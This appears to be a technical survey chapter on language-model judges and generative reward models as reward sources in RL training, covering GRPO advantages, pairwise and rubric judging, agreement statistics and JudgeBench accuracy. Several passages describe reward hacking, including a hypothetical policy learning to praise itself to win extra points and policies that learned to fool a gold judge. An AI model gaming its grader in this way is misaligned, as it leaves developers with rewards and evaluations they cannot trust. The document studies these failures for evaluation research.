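# Evaluating language-model judges and generative reward models as sources of reward

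## How a language model's verdict becomes a reward

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further with reinforcement learning. During this stage, the model being trained is called the policy. It writes answers to prompts, a grader gives each answer a number called the reward, and the training algorithm updates the policy's weights to make highly graded answers more likely. Increasingly, the grader is also a language model. A language model prompted or trained to grade or compare answers is called a judge.

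Some prompts need no judge. If a maths problem has a known final answer, or a programming task comes with tests, a short program can decide whether the policy got it right. Even then, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out, the developer has to choose what to reward (style or length, say, as well as correctness) and by how much. But a request for medical advice or a short story has many good answers and no answer key. People can grade such answers, but not fast enough to keep up with training. When the chipmaker NVIDIA trained its Nemotron 3 Nano model on open-ended prompts, each training step used 128 prompts with 16 answers apiece, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which meant grading 2,048 answers before the next step could begin.

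Even with an answer key, a program can mark a correct answer wrong. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) gives examples, such as a popular checking program rejecting a correct formula because the policy had written "-4in" and the key had the same symbols in another order. Training a small model on problems of this kind, with that program as grader, raised its average score on a set of benchmarks from 13.3 to 16.3. Training it with a strong language model judging whether answer and key were equivalent raised the average to 31.8 instead.

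### Kinds of reward source

A rule-based checker is a program that compares an answer with a key or runs tests. It takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it works only where someone can write down the rule.

A scalar reward model is a language model with its output layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number and no text. In the classic version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to a prompt x and choose one. Training then pushes the number for the chosen answer y_c above the number for the rejected answer y_r by minimising this loss:

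loss = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts the gap between the two scores into the model's probability that the chosen answer wins. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69, while a gap of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13. The loss depends only on the gap, so the scores have no fixed zero point. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists the usual complaints about such models. Nobody can see why an answer got its score, and the new output layer makes little use of the underlying model's ability to write.

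A prompted judge does write. The developer takes a general-purpose model and gives it instructions. The prompt in *Generative Reward Models* (2024) is typical: it presents a user's question with two answers and tells the model to act as an impartial judge, to weigh helpfulness, accuracy, depth and a few other qualities, and to start with a short explanation. It also forbids the model to let the order or the length of the answers influence the decision. (Whether models obey is a matter for measurement.)

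A language-model judge becomes a generative reward model when its verdicts are used to set rewards in training. A prompted judge can do this without further training, but developers often train one for the purpose. NVIDIA's is a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. It reads a conversation and two candidate answers and reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of each before scoring them, which makes it a reasoning judge. It then gives each answer a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking score from 1 (the first answer is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). NVIDIA trained the judge by reinforcement learning, with a reward that fell as its scores moved further from the labels in the data. NVIDIA says it chose a generative reward model because such models handle answers unlike those in their training data better than scalar ones do, which leaves the policy fewer weaknesses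 to exploit.

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek kept rule-based checkers for tasks that are easy to verify and dropped scalar reward models for the rest. Instead, the policy itself acts as the judge, using rubrics, and is trained jointly to generate answers and to judge them.

### One prompt through a training step

For example, the policy might receive the prompt "What should I do about a mild burn?" and sample eight answers. Because sampling is random, the answers vary in quality. A judge reads each one and gives it a whole-number score from 0 to 9. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this group size and scale in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, but the scores below are invented.

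A score of 7 means little to the training algorithm until it has something to compare it with. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a further model, often about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the other answers to the same prompt supply the comparison. Each answer's reward r_i becomes an advantage A_i:

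A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from all the scores in the group. The scores for the eight answers about the burn add up to 40, so the mean is 5. The squared distances from the mean add up to 32, an average of 4 per answer, so the standard deviation is √4 = 2.

| Answer | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | −1 | −0.5 |
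| 3 | 9 | +4 | +2.0 |
| 4 | 4 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 2 | −3 | −1.5 |
| 6 | 7 | +2 | +1.0 |
| 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | −1 | −0.5 |

The update raises the probability of answers 3 and 6 and lowers that of answers 2, 4, 5 and 8. Answers 1 and 7 contribute nothing to the update. Every token (a word or piece of a word) receives the advantage of the whole answer, so the update lowers the probability of even a sound sentence in answer 5.

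Now suppose the judge had been harsher and had taken two points off every answer. The scores become 3, 2, 7, 2, 0, 5, 3 and 2, and the mean drops to 3. Answer 3 is still 4 points above the mean, the standard deviation is still 2, and the advantage is still 2. The same holds for any constant c:

( (r_i + c) − (mean(r) + c) ) / std(r + c) = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

So a judge can score answers far too high or far too low and still train the same policy, provided that it errs by the same amount on every answer to a prompt. But an error on a single answer changes the update for all eight. If the judge gives answer 3 a 5 instead of a 9, the mean falls to 4.5 and the standard deviation to about 1.3. Answer 3 loses most of its advantage, while the advantage of answer 6 rises from 1.0 to about 1.9 and those of answers 1 and 7 rise from 0 to about 0.4.

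Dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of how widely the scores are spread. If every gap in the table were a tenth of its size, so that the scores ran from 4.7 to 5.4, the advantages would be the same, because the standard deviation would shrink too. Answers with nearly equal scores can therefore change the policy as much as answers with very different ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a proposal to leave the division out for this reason. Doing so puts less weight on hard questions that the policy nearly always fails, where a rare success is worth learning from. *OR Else* (2026) notes that implementations also differ in small ways. Some compute the standard deviation by dividing by seven instead of eight, which would cut the top advantage here from 2.0 to 1.87. Most add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all the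 rewards are equal. In that case every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

### Turning a verdict into a number

The burn example took the simplest route, a whole-number score for one answer at a time. Scoring each answer alone is pointwise judging. Its weakness is coarseness, since with ten possible scores and eight answers some will usually coincide. Liu and colleagues got a finer number out of the same judge by using the probabilities behind the score. Before a language model writes a digit, it assigns a probability to each possible digit, and the expected score is the average of the scores, weighted by those probabilities:

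s = Σ x · p(x), summed over the possible scores x

If the judge puts 10% probability on a 6, 60% on a 7 and 30% on an 8 for one answer, the expected score is 7.2. If it puts 30% on a 6, 60% on a 7 and 10% on an 8 for another, the expected score is 6.8. The most likely digit is 7 for both answers, but the expected score is higher for the first.

Pairwise judging puts two answers to the same prompt side by side and asks which is better. To get a reward for each answer, Liu and colleagues ran every answer against every other in its group and took its average win rate. In a group of eight, an answer that beats five of the other seven gets 5/7, or about 0.71. Since each comparison has exactly one winner, the rewards in a group always average 1/2. (Liu and colleagues put this average at zero, which doesn't follow from their formula, but GRPO subtracts the mean, so the slip changes nothing.)

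The case for comparing answers is that GRPO uses only how each answer's reward compares with the others in its group. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tournament-GRPO* that a judge has trouble placing a long, many-sided answer on an absolute scale, and that pointwise scores may barely differ between answers to one prompt, or may all drift to the top as the policy improves. A win rate avoids the absolute scale, but it doesn't record progress. Even if all eight answers are twice as good as last week's, their average reward is still 1/2. To measure progress, Liu and colleagues also tested the policy against a fixed opponent, OpenAI's GPT-4o.

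The larger drawback is the number of calls to the judge. Pointwise judging takes one call per answer, while comparing all pairs in a group of G answers takes G(G − 1)/2. Eight answers need 28 calls and sixteen need 120, so doubling the group roughly quadruples the work. Liu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as with a pointwise one on the same hardware. Some developers compare all pairs anyway, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that NVIDIA did so to keep the quality of the signal high. For the earlier Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA had arranged the sixteen answers in a circle and compared each with the next, which takes 16 calls. Each answer's reward is the average of the helpfulness scores from its two matches. Yang and colleagues instead ran knockout tournaments. A tournament of eight answers takes seven matches, so three reshuffled tournaments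 take 21 calls, compared with 28 for all pairs.

A rubric breaks the judgement up. It is a list of criteria, each with a weight, and the judge decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, define the reward as the weighted share of criteria met:

r = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

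For the burn, a rubric might give 5 points for advising cool running water, 3 for saying when to see a doctor and 2 for warning against ice, with −4 for recommending butter. The positive weights add up to 10, so an answer that advises cool running water and warns against ice earns 7/10. If it also recommends butter, it drops to 3/10. The judge can also score each criterion by degree instead of yes or no, so *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) writes the reward as a weighted sum of criterion scores.

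Rubrics can be used with either pointwise or pairwise judging, because a rubric specifies what the judge looks for, while "pointwise" and "pairwise" describe how many answers it sees at once. The tournaments of Yang and colleagues, for instance, use rubrics to guide comparisons. Using a rubric still requires a good judge. In training, the judge has to decide whether a vague sentence about seeking help if worried meets the criterion "says when to see a doctor".

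### Ranking, selecting and training

Judges are also used outside training, and much of what researchers know about them comes from those uses. The most familiar is ranking finished models. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), judges compared 22 models on 750 prompts. Comparing every pair of models took 173,250 comparisons per judge, while comparing every model with one fixed opponent, the anchor, took 16,500. A judge can be wrong about many individual answers and still rank the models correctly, as long as its errors don't favour one model over another.

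Best-of-N selection requires more precision from the judge. The policy samples N answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The judge has to identify the best answer to that particular prompt, and a tie for the highest score leaves the choice to chance. Such ties are more common than one might expect. The judge in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) used only about 20 different values on a scale from 0 to 100. A larger N also gives the judge more chances to pick an answer that it overrates. But selection doesn't train the policy, so these mistakes don't affect the answers it samples for later prompts.

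The policy adapts to the judge only during training. Suppose a judge gives an extra point to any answer that ends by praising itself. In a ranking, this flaw helps models that already write such answers. In best-of-N, it changes the choice between some closely scored answers. In training, the few answers with self-praise get a higher advantage, so the next batch contains more of them, until nearly all answers include it. Once every answer in a group gets the extra point, it cancels out of the advantage. Training then stops reinforcing self-praise, but the policy keeps the habit because nothing in the reward penalizes it.

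This is a small case of reward hacking: the policy's reward keeps rising while the quality that the reward was meant to track stalls or falls. Experimenters can't detect this from the reward curve alone, because reward also rises when the policy is improving. They therefore use a gold judge, a stronger judge whose scores are treated as the truth and are not used to reward the policy. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It labelled the data for training their smaller judges, the smaller judges rewarded the policies, and gpt-oss-120b then graded the results. A policy is hacking the reward when its scores from the judge that rewards it go up while its scores from the gold judge go down. The gold judge is also a language model, and some of the policies in these experiments learned to fool it too.

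Finding this out by training is slow. The longest runs by Liu and colleagues took around 120 hours on four machines with eight graphics processors each, plus another four machines to host the reasoning judges. Testing a judge on a fixed set of answers takes a small fraction of that, and researchers have built many such tests of agreement with people, accuracy and bias. All of them are run before any policy can adapt to the judge. Which of these measurements show that a judge is fit to be a reward source?

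## Agreement with human preferences

The most common test of a judge is to run it on answers that people have already graded and count how often its verdicts match theirs. The practice goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023), which tested whether GPT-4 could replace human raters of chatbots. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions on writing, maths, coding and other subjects. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. On the first-turn answers in MT-Bench, excluding ties, GPT-4 picked the same winner as a human expert 85% of the time, while two experts picked the same winner 81% of the time. With ties counted as a third verdict, agreement drops to 66% and 63%.

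Zheng and colleagues wanted a cheap way to rank finished chatbots, and a ranking can be right despite many errors on individual answers. Developers have since used the same test, agreement with human preferences, on judges that set rewards, where such errors do more harm.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but a useless judge can score well on it. Suppose people accept 90 of 100 answers and a judge accepts all 100. Raw agreement is 90%, though the judge does nothing to separate the answers people accept from those they reject.

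Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned verdicts at random in the same overall proportions as before. For the judge that accepts everything, p_e = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so κ = 0. Perfect agreement gives κ = 1. When a judge chooses between two answers and each position wins half the time, p_e is 0.5, so GPT-4's 85% corresponds to a kappa of 0.70.

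In its basic form kappa treats all disagreements alike. On a five-point scale, a 4 against a 5 counts as heavily as a 1 against a 5. Krippendorff's alpha takes the size of the disagreement into account, and it also copes with more than two raters and with missing ratings:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

For numerical scores, D_o is the average squared difference between ratings of the same answer, and D_e is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the whole pool. Suppose a person scores four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the judge scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5. Raw agreement is zero, but every gap is only one point, so D_o = 1. D_e is about 3.43, which gives an alpha of 0.71.

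Alpha penalises a judge that scores every answer one point too high, although this constant error has no effect in GRPO. A rank correlation such as Spearman's compares only the order of the scores, so it would be 1 for this judge. For a judge used as a reward source, the order of answers to the same prompt matters more than the level of the scores, so a judge with a middling alpha may still be usable.

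### How training papers check their judges

Several papers from 2026 check a judge against at most a few hundred human labels. In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to carry out tasks on Android phones and used a language model to judge whether each attempt had succeeded. They compared the judge's verdicts with human labels on 296 recorded attempts. The best version of the judge, which saw every screenshot and action, agreed with people on 90% of the English tasks and 89% of the Chinese ones. These figures are probably slightly too high, because the researchers used the same labels to choose among versions of the judge.

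A sample of 100 answers gives only a rough estimate of how often a judge agrees with people. If the judge matches people on 90 of them, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or three percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way and, after a small correction because the rate is close to 100%, runs from about 83% to 95% (the exact limits depend on the formula). The result is therefore compatible with a judge that disagrees with people on anywhere from one answer in twenty to one in six. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many labels.

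*Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang et al., 2026) trained small models to answer factual questions from memory and used the same judge, Qwen2.5-72B, for both the rewards and the final test grades. If the policies had learned to exploit the judge's errors, their test scores would have risen too. The researchers therefore collected human labels for 200 answers. The judge agreed with 92% of the labels, and all of its errors were rejections of correct answers. The answers were easy to judge, though, because the prompt included the reference answer and the policy's answers were only a few words long.

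A study may check one of its judges against human raters but not the judge that sets the reward. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens trained 11 models to satisfy simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement to do something harmful. One judge predicted the user's satisfaction and set the reward. Another, GPT-4.1 mini, scored the harm in the answers. The three researchers rated 150 answers themselves, without seeing the harm judge's scores. Compared with the average of two human raters, the harm judge had an alpha of 0.786 and the third human 0.807. The judge's rank correlation was slightly higher than the third human's, at 0.831 against 0.822. The researchers attribute the difference to the judge rating some kinds of answer as less harmful than people did, which lowers alpha but has little effect on the ranking. They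 checked the reward judge only against another language model, and the two agreed poorly.

### From agreement to a better policy

Papers that report agreement seldom spell out why it should qualify a judge to set rewards. The reasoning seems to be something like this:

1. People's labels mark the better answer.
2. The judge matches people's labels.
3. So the judge marks the better answer.
4. So training on the judge's verdicts will produce a better policy.

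Sampling error is the main worry about step 2. The claim about people's labels needs more care, because people make mistakes, and a judge that makes the same mistakes gets a higher agreement score.

Suppose that labels are right on 85 of 100 pairs, and that a judge is right on 90, with mistakes unrelated to the labellers'. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.765 + 0.015 = 0.78

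So a judge that is more accurate than the labels agrees with them only 78% of the time. Other judges tested on the same 100 pairs would fare as follows:

| Judge | Pairs judged correctly | Pairs on which it agrees with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100 | 85 |
| Makes 10 mistakes, unrelated to the labellers' | 90 | 78 |
| Makes 15 mistakes, 10 of them shared with the labellers | 85 | 90 |
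| Makes exactly the labellers' 15 mistakes | 85 | 100 |

Ranking these judges by their agreement with human preferences would put them in nearly the reverse of their true order. A perfect judge could agree with the human raters at most 85% of the time here, so a higher figure is a sign that the judge shares the raters' mistakes.

The same arithmetic applies to the results of Zheng and colleagues. If two experts agree 81% of the time and their mistakes are independent, each is right about 89% of the time. GPT-4's 85% agreement with an expert would then imply that it was right about 94% of the time. But the agreement figures would also fit if GPT-4 was no more accurate than the experts and shared some of their biases, such as favoring a confident tone. When Zheng and colleagues showed experts GPT-4's verdicts in cases of disagreement, the experts were willing to change their choice about a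 third of the time, which fits either explanation. Distinguishing between the two requires pairs where the right answer is known independently. JudgeBench, a 2024 test set, uses such pairs on the grounds that crowd workers' preferences are a poor guide to correctness on hard questions.

Labels also get noisier as answers get closer in quality. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), experts compared pairs of research proposals. When they compared a trained model's proposals with ones derived from published papers, the two sides won equally often, and the experts were unanimous on only 5% to 12% of pairs, depending on the criterion. They were unanimous on 27% to 32% of pairs when they compared the trained model's proposals with those of a model that had only been prompted.

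This matters for training because GRPO compares several answers from one policy to the same prompt, and those answers are often similar. Validation samples tend to be more varied. The 150 answers that Eshuijs and colleagues rated came from all 11 models and covered a wide range of harm scores, which makes it easier for any two raters to rank them the same way. A judge could do well on such a sample and still rank eight similar answers about a burn little better than chance.

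### Does agreement survive training?

Even if the judge marks the better answer today, step 4 requires it to keep doing so as the answers change. Suppose that 2 in 100 of the early answers contain a trick that the judge always approves and people always reject. On the rest, the judge and people agree 92% of the time. Overall agreement is 0.98 × 0.92, or about 90%, and a sample of 100 answers has a 13% chance of containing no example of the trick. Training then rewards the trick until half of the answers contain it. The judge is unchanged, but its agreement with people falls to 0.5 × 0.92, or 46%.

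To find out whether anything like this has happened, researchers have to collect human labels again after training. Beechey and colleagues validated their judge on existing recordings before they trained the policy. Eshuijs and colleagues labelled answers without knowing the training step, but report one agreement figure for all of them together. Yang, Zang and colleagues did make the comparison, with 100 answers from before training and 100 from after:

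| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and people both accept | 45 | 59 |
| Judge and people both reject | 44 | 36 |
| Judge accepts, people reject | 0 | 0 |
| Judge rejects, people accept | 11 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 89% | 95% |

Kappa, calculated from these counts, rises from 0.78 to 0.89. The six-point rise in raw agreement could easily be chance with samples of this size, but a large fall would have shown up. The other five judges tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, also accepted no wrong answers before or after training.

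Yang, Zang and colleagues conclude that reward hacking didn't produce their gains. I am a little more cautious about the size of the gains.

The reading is fair, but only 36 of the answers from after training were wrong by the human labels, so the judge could be accepting as many as 8% of wrong answers without the sample showing it. The judge also accepted 14 more answers after training than before (59, up from 45), while people accepted only 8 more (64, up from 56). The gains differ because the judge rejected fewer correct answers after training. Perhaps the policies learned to phrase what they knew in a form that the judge recognised, as well as to recall more facts. With only 100 answers from before training and 100 from after, the difference may also be due to chance.

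A judge without a reference answer has much less to check a response against, and a policy that writes long answers has far more ways to mislead the judge. The result from short factual answers is therefore weak evidence about judging essays or medical advice.

### Where people are the only standard

Human judgement is the best available standard for much of what policies write. If most readers find a condolence letter cold, then it is cold, and no answer key could show otherwise. People's reactions are a large part of what "better" means in such cases, so it mostly doesn't make sense to call a labeller's preference a mistake. Labellers may disagree simply because their tastes differ. If 60% of readers prefer one of two letters, a judge that always picks the majority's favourite will agree with a randomly chosen reader 60% of the time, and no judge can do better on that pair.

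It matters which reactions developers collect. One of the users Eshuijs and colleagues simulated wanted to drink and was looking for an excuse. An answer that supplies the excuse may well get a higher satisfaction score than one that doesn't, but few people would call it more helpful.

Expert work is harder still, because there may be no answer key and the experts may disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could judge proposals for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

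Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, close to chance. After the discussions, agreement was 68% among researchers who reported strong confidence, but 49% across all confidence levels. To build the test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that experts agree with the labels on these pairs 77% of the time.

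The recorded discussions suggest some reasons for the disagreements. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work. Better labelling could remove these mistakes. But 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views of how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty. In these cases it isn't clear that either label was wrong. Limited time may also have contributed. Researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals before the discussions, or six minutes per proposal, and a commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that the resources allowed a considered opinion.

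The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of pairs. With 92 pairs, guessing usually matches between about 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 was close to the top of that range and the other models were within it. Some proposals also appear in as many as ten pairs, which makes the test less informative than one with 92 independent pairs. Fable 5's score also depended on how much it reasoned, rising from 48% at the lowest effort setting to 60% at the highest.

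The models scored low partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, though their instructions included a rubric telling the human raters not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues also tried showing models examples of the researchers' preferences. This helped some models, but their written justifications suggest that they often only looked up which techniques a particular researcher liked. Doing so can raise a judge's agreement with researchers without making it better at telling good research from bad.

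Some kinds of taste can be measured against an external standard. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures taste in designing experiments by results. A model gets a fixed research problem and decides which experiments to run, a separate coding agent carries them out, and the score depends on how much computing the model needs to match an expert's result. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human attempts, with an estimated efficiency 2.3 times theirs (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This shows that researchers can sometimes judge taste by outcomes instead of opinion. Designing experiments is a different skill from comparing proposals, though, so the result doesn't show that the models were right and the experts wrong in TASTE. Using this method as a reward would also take a lot of computing, because each run in *TasteVal* could use up to 40 hours on an H100 processor and a single training step may need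 thousands of grades.

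## Accuracy on pairs with a provably right answer

A checkable pair is two answers to the same question, where an answer key or test shows that one is correct and the other is wrong. A judge therefore can't score higher by making the same mistakes as people. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) introduced a dataset of the same name with 350 such pairs.

They start from the principle that a judge should check first whether an answer follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and only then whether its style is good. In their example, the question asks for the capital of Spain. "Barcelona" should beat "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't attempt to answer the question. By the same ranking, a curt "Madrid" should beat an elegant paragraph in favour of Barcelona. People can judge instruction-following and style fairly easily, but correctness becomes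 harder to judge as questions get harder, and a labeller short of time may choose whichever answer is longer or sounds more plausible.

The ranking is an assumption, and it fits some prompts badly. In a condolence letter, for example, style is most of what matters. JudgeBench mainly tests the middle step, correctness, because the two answers in a pair usually attempt the same task in the same style, and one is wrong.

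### How the pairs were made

To make pairs, Tan and colleagues sampled several answers to each question from a single model, GPT-4o, and kept only the questions to which it had given both right and wrong answers. They reasoned that a model that can't answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They decided against pairing a right answer from one model with a wrong answer from another because a weak model's mistakes may be too easy to spot, a judge could go by differences in style, and judges may favour answers from their own model.

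GPT-4o gave both right and wrong answers to 347 of 1,400 multiple-choice questions, so most questions drop out at this stage. In the remaining pairs, right answers average 562 tokens and wrong ones 561, so preferring longer answers gives a judge no advantage on average.

A program graded the multiple-choice answers by looking for the chosen letter, which GPT-4o had to repeat five times. In one case GPT-4o picked the right option, I, but wrote "IIIIi", and the program marked it wrong. A pair that used this as its incorrect answer would contain two correct answers. To catch such errors, Tan and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini compare each answer with the key, ignoring format, and threw out answers on which it disagreed with the program. The two graders agreed on 97.7% of GPT-4o's multiple-choice answers.

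| Category | Source of the questions | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro: college-level multiple choice in 14 subjects | 154 |
| Reasoning | LiveBench: logic puzzles and similar problems | 98 |
| Mathematics | LiveBench: competition problems | 56 |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench: programming-contest tasks | 42 |

This selection is also useful for studying rewards, because JudgeBench consists of prompts that GPT-4o sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. With an accurate judge of correctness, GRPO learns only from prompts on which the policy has such mixed results.

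### Scoring in both orders

Some judges change their verdict when the two answers swap places (the section "Position bias" covers the causes), so Tan and colleagues tested each judge on every pair in both orders. A pair counts as correct if the judge picks the right answer in both orders, or picks it in one and declares a tie in the other. It does not count if the judge picks a different answer in each order or declares a tie in both. Strict accuracy is the share of pairs that count as correct.

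For a judge that never declares a tie, strict accuracy follows from two simpler numbers. Let a be the share of pairs on which the judge is right in both orders, and f the share on which it is right in exactly one. On the remaining pairs it is wrong twice. Being right in exactly one order means that the swap changed the winner, so f is the flip rate. Pairs in the first group contribute two correct verdicts out of two and pairs in the second group contribute one, which makes the average accuracy per order a + f/2. Strict accuracy is a, so:

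strict accuracy = average accuracy per order − (flip rate)/2

A judge with 75% average accuracy and a 30% flip rate, shown 100 pairs twice each, is right both times on 60 pairs, right once on 30 and wrong both times on 10. That makes 150 correct verdicts out of 200, or 75%, but its strict accuracy is 60% because strict accuracy counts only the pairs it gets right both times.

Chance performance also depends on the flip rate. Here are three judges that know nothing:

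| How the judge guesses | Average accuracy per order | Flip rate | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a new coin for every verdict | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Always picks the answer in the first slot | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Picks one answer at random and keeps to it after the swap | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Real models come close to these cases. Nandakishore (2026), in *CLM-as-a-Judge*, tested two small models that choose between answers without writing any text. Both were at chance on JudgeBench when scored per order, the first at 47.5% and the second at 49.8%. Across all the benchmarks, the first had a flip rate of 0.02% and the second 44%. If those rates held on JudgeBench, the strict rule would give the first about 47% and the second about 28%, though neither distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

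Tan and colleagues are too harsh in concluding that GPT-4o, which scored 50.9% when told to give a verdict without explanation, does no better than random guessing. They compare their results with 50%, which only a guesser whose verdicts don't depend on the order of the responses would reach. If GPT-4o's flip rate was 20%, for example, it was right in about 61% of its individual verdicts.

The same point explains most of the very low scores in the original results. Several open models fine-tuned by other groups as judges scored far below 50%: PandaLM got 13.1%, JudgeLM-7B 25.1% and Prometheus 2 7B 34.9%. Mostly, training had not taught them to prefer wrong answers. JudgeLM-7B contradicted itself on 59.7% of pairs and picked the first slot 399 times, against 229 for the second. Its average accuracy per order was at most 55%, a ceiling close to the level of guessing and far above 25.1%. PandaLM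 declared a tie in 479 of its 700 verdicts, and one version of Prometheus 2 gave 246 verdicts with no usable choice. PandaLM and JudgeLM could also read only 2,048 tokens at once, so Tan and colleagues had to cut off the beginnings of long answers. The lowest scores came from the untuned Mistral 7B. With one prompt, it picked the first slot in 624 of 700 verdicts and got 7.4%, close to the zero that a judge would score by always picking the first slot.

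Swapping the order of the answers doesn't affect scalar reward models, because they score each answer separately. Their strict accuracy therefore equals their average accuracy. When choices are unrelated to correctness, a scalar reward model gets a strict accuracy of 50%, while a judge can get anything from 0% to 50%.

The company Skywork trained both a scalar reward model and a judge on Llama 3.1 8B. On JudgeBench the scalar model scored 62.3% and the judge 53.4%. But the judge never declared a tie and had a flip rate of 18.9%. It was right in one of the two orders on each flipped pair, so its average accuracy per order was 53.4 + 18.9/2 ≈ 62.9%. The scoring rule therefore accounts for the whole nine-point gap. A developer who ran this judge in both orders and settled contradictions by tossing a coin would get the right answer about as often as with the scalar model, but would need two calls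 per pair.

### Scores in 2024 and in 2026

In their main comparison, which is now dated, Tan and colleagues prompted each judge to write its own answer before comparing the two given answers. GPT-4o scored 56.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3%, the same as the best scalar reward model, a Skywork model with 27 billion parameters. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before it replies, scored 70.6%, 76.6% and 80.9% at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

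The best general-purpose models of 2026 score between 93% and 95%. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested four on the original 350 pairs but didn't use the strict rule. Each judge gave a probability that an answer was better, and the answer with the higher average over both orders won. A judge can therefore get the point even when it prefers different answers in the two orders. Its strict accuracy must lie between the reported score and that score minus the flip rate, a range added in the last column.

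| Judge | Score, orders averaged | Flip rate | Range for strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% | 2.6% | 92.1–94.7% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93.1% | 1.4% | 91.7–93.1% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 84.4% | 9.7% | 74.7–84.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, without reasoning | 70.1% | 29.3% | 40.8–70.1% |

The range matters little for the top two and a great deal for Haiku. At first sight Haiku's 70.1% beats the 64.3% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet two years earlier. But Subramanian also gives Haiku's accuracy on single calls as 69.9%, and subtracting half the flip rate leaves a strict accuracy of about 55%, slightly below GPT-4o's in 2024. (The prompts differ too, since Haiku had to give its verdict without working anything out in writing.)

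Other studies found similar top accuracies. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared seventeen judges on the 350 pairs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first with 93.1%. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 93.5% for Kimi-K3 but only 71.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Smaller models have improved as well. He, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process*, used an enlarged set of 620 pairs, on which Qwen3.5-35B scored 87.4% and gpt-oss-20b 69.8%. Making the judge weigh explicit criteria against each other before scoring raised the weaker model to 75.4% but did nothing for the stronger one. Among scalar reward models, a newer Skywork model with 8 billion parameters reached 76.4% in Nandakishore's tests. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, prompted as judges with their reasoning switched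 off, got 61.1% and 61.5%. So a scalar reward model can still beat a judge several times its size, provided that the judge doesn't reason. (The next section covers judges trained specifically to do so.)

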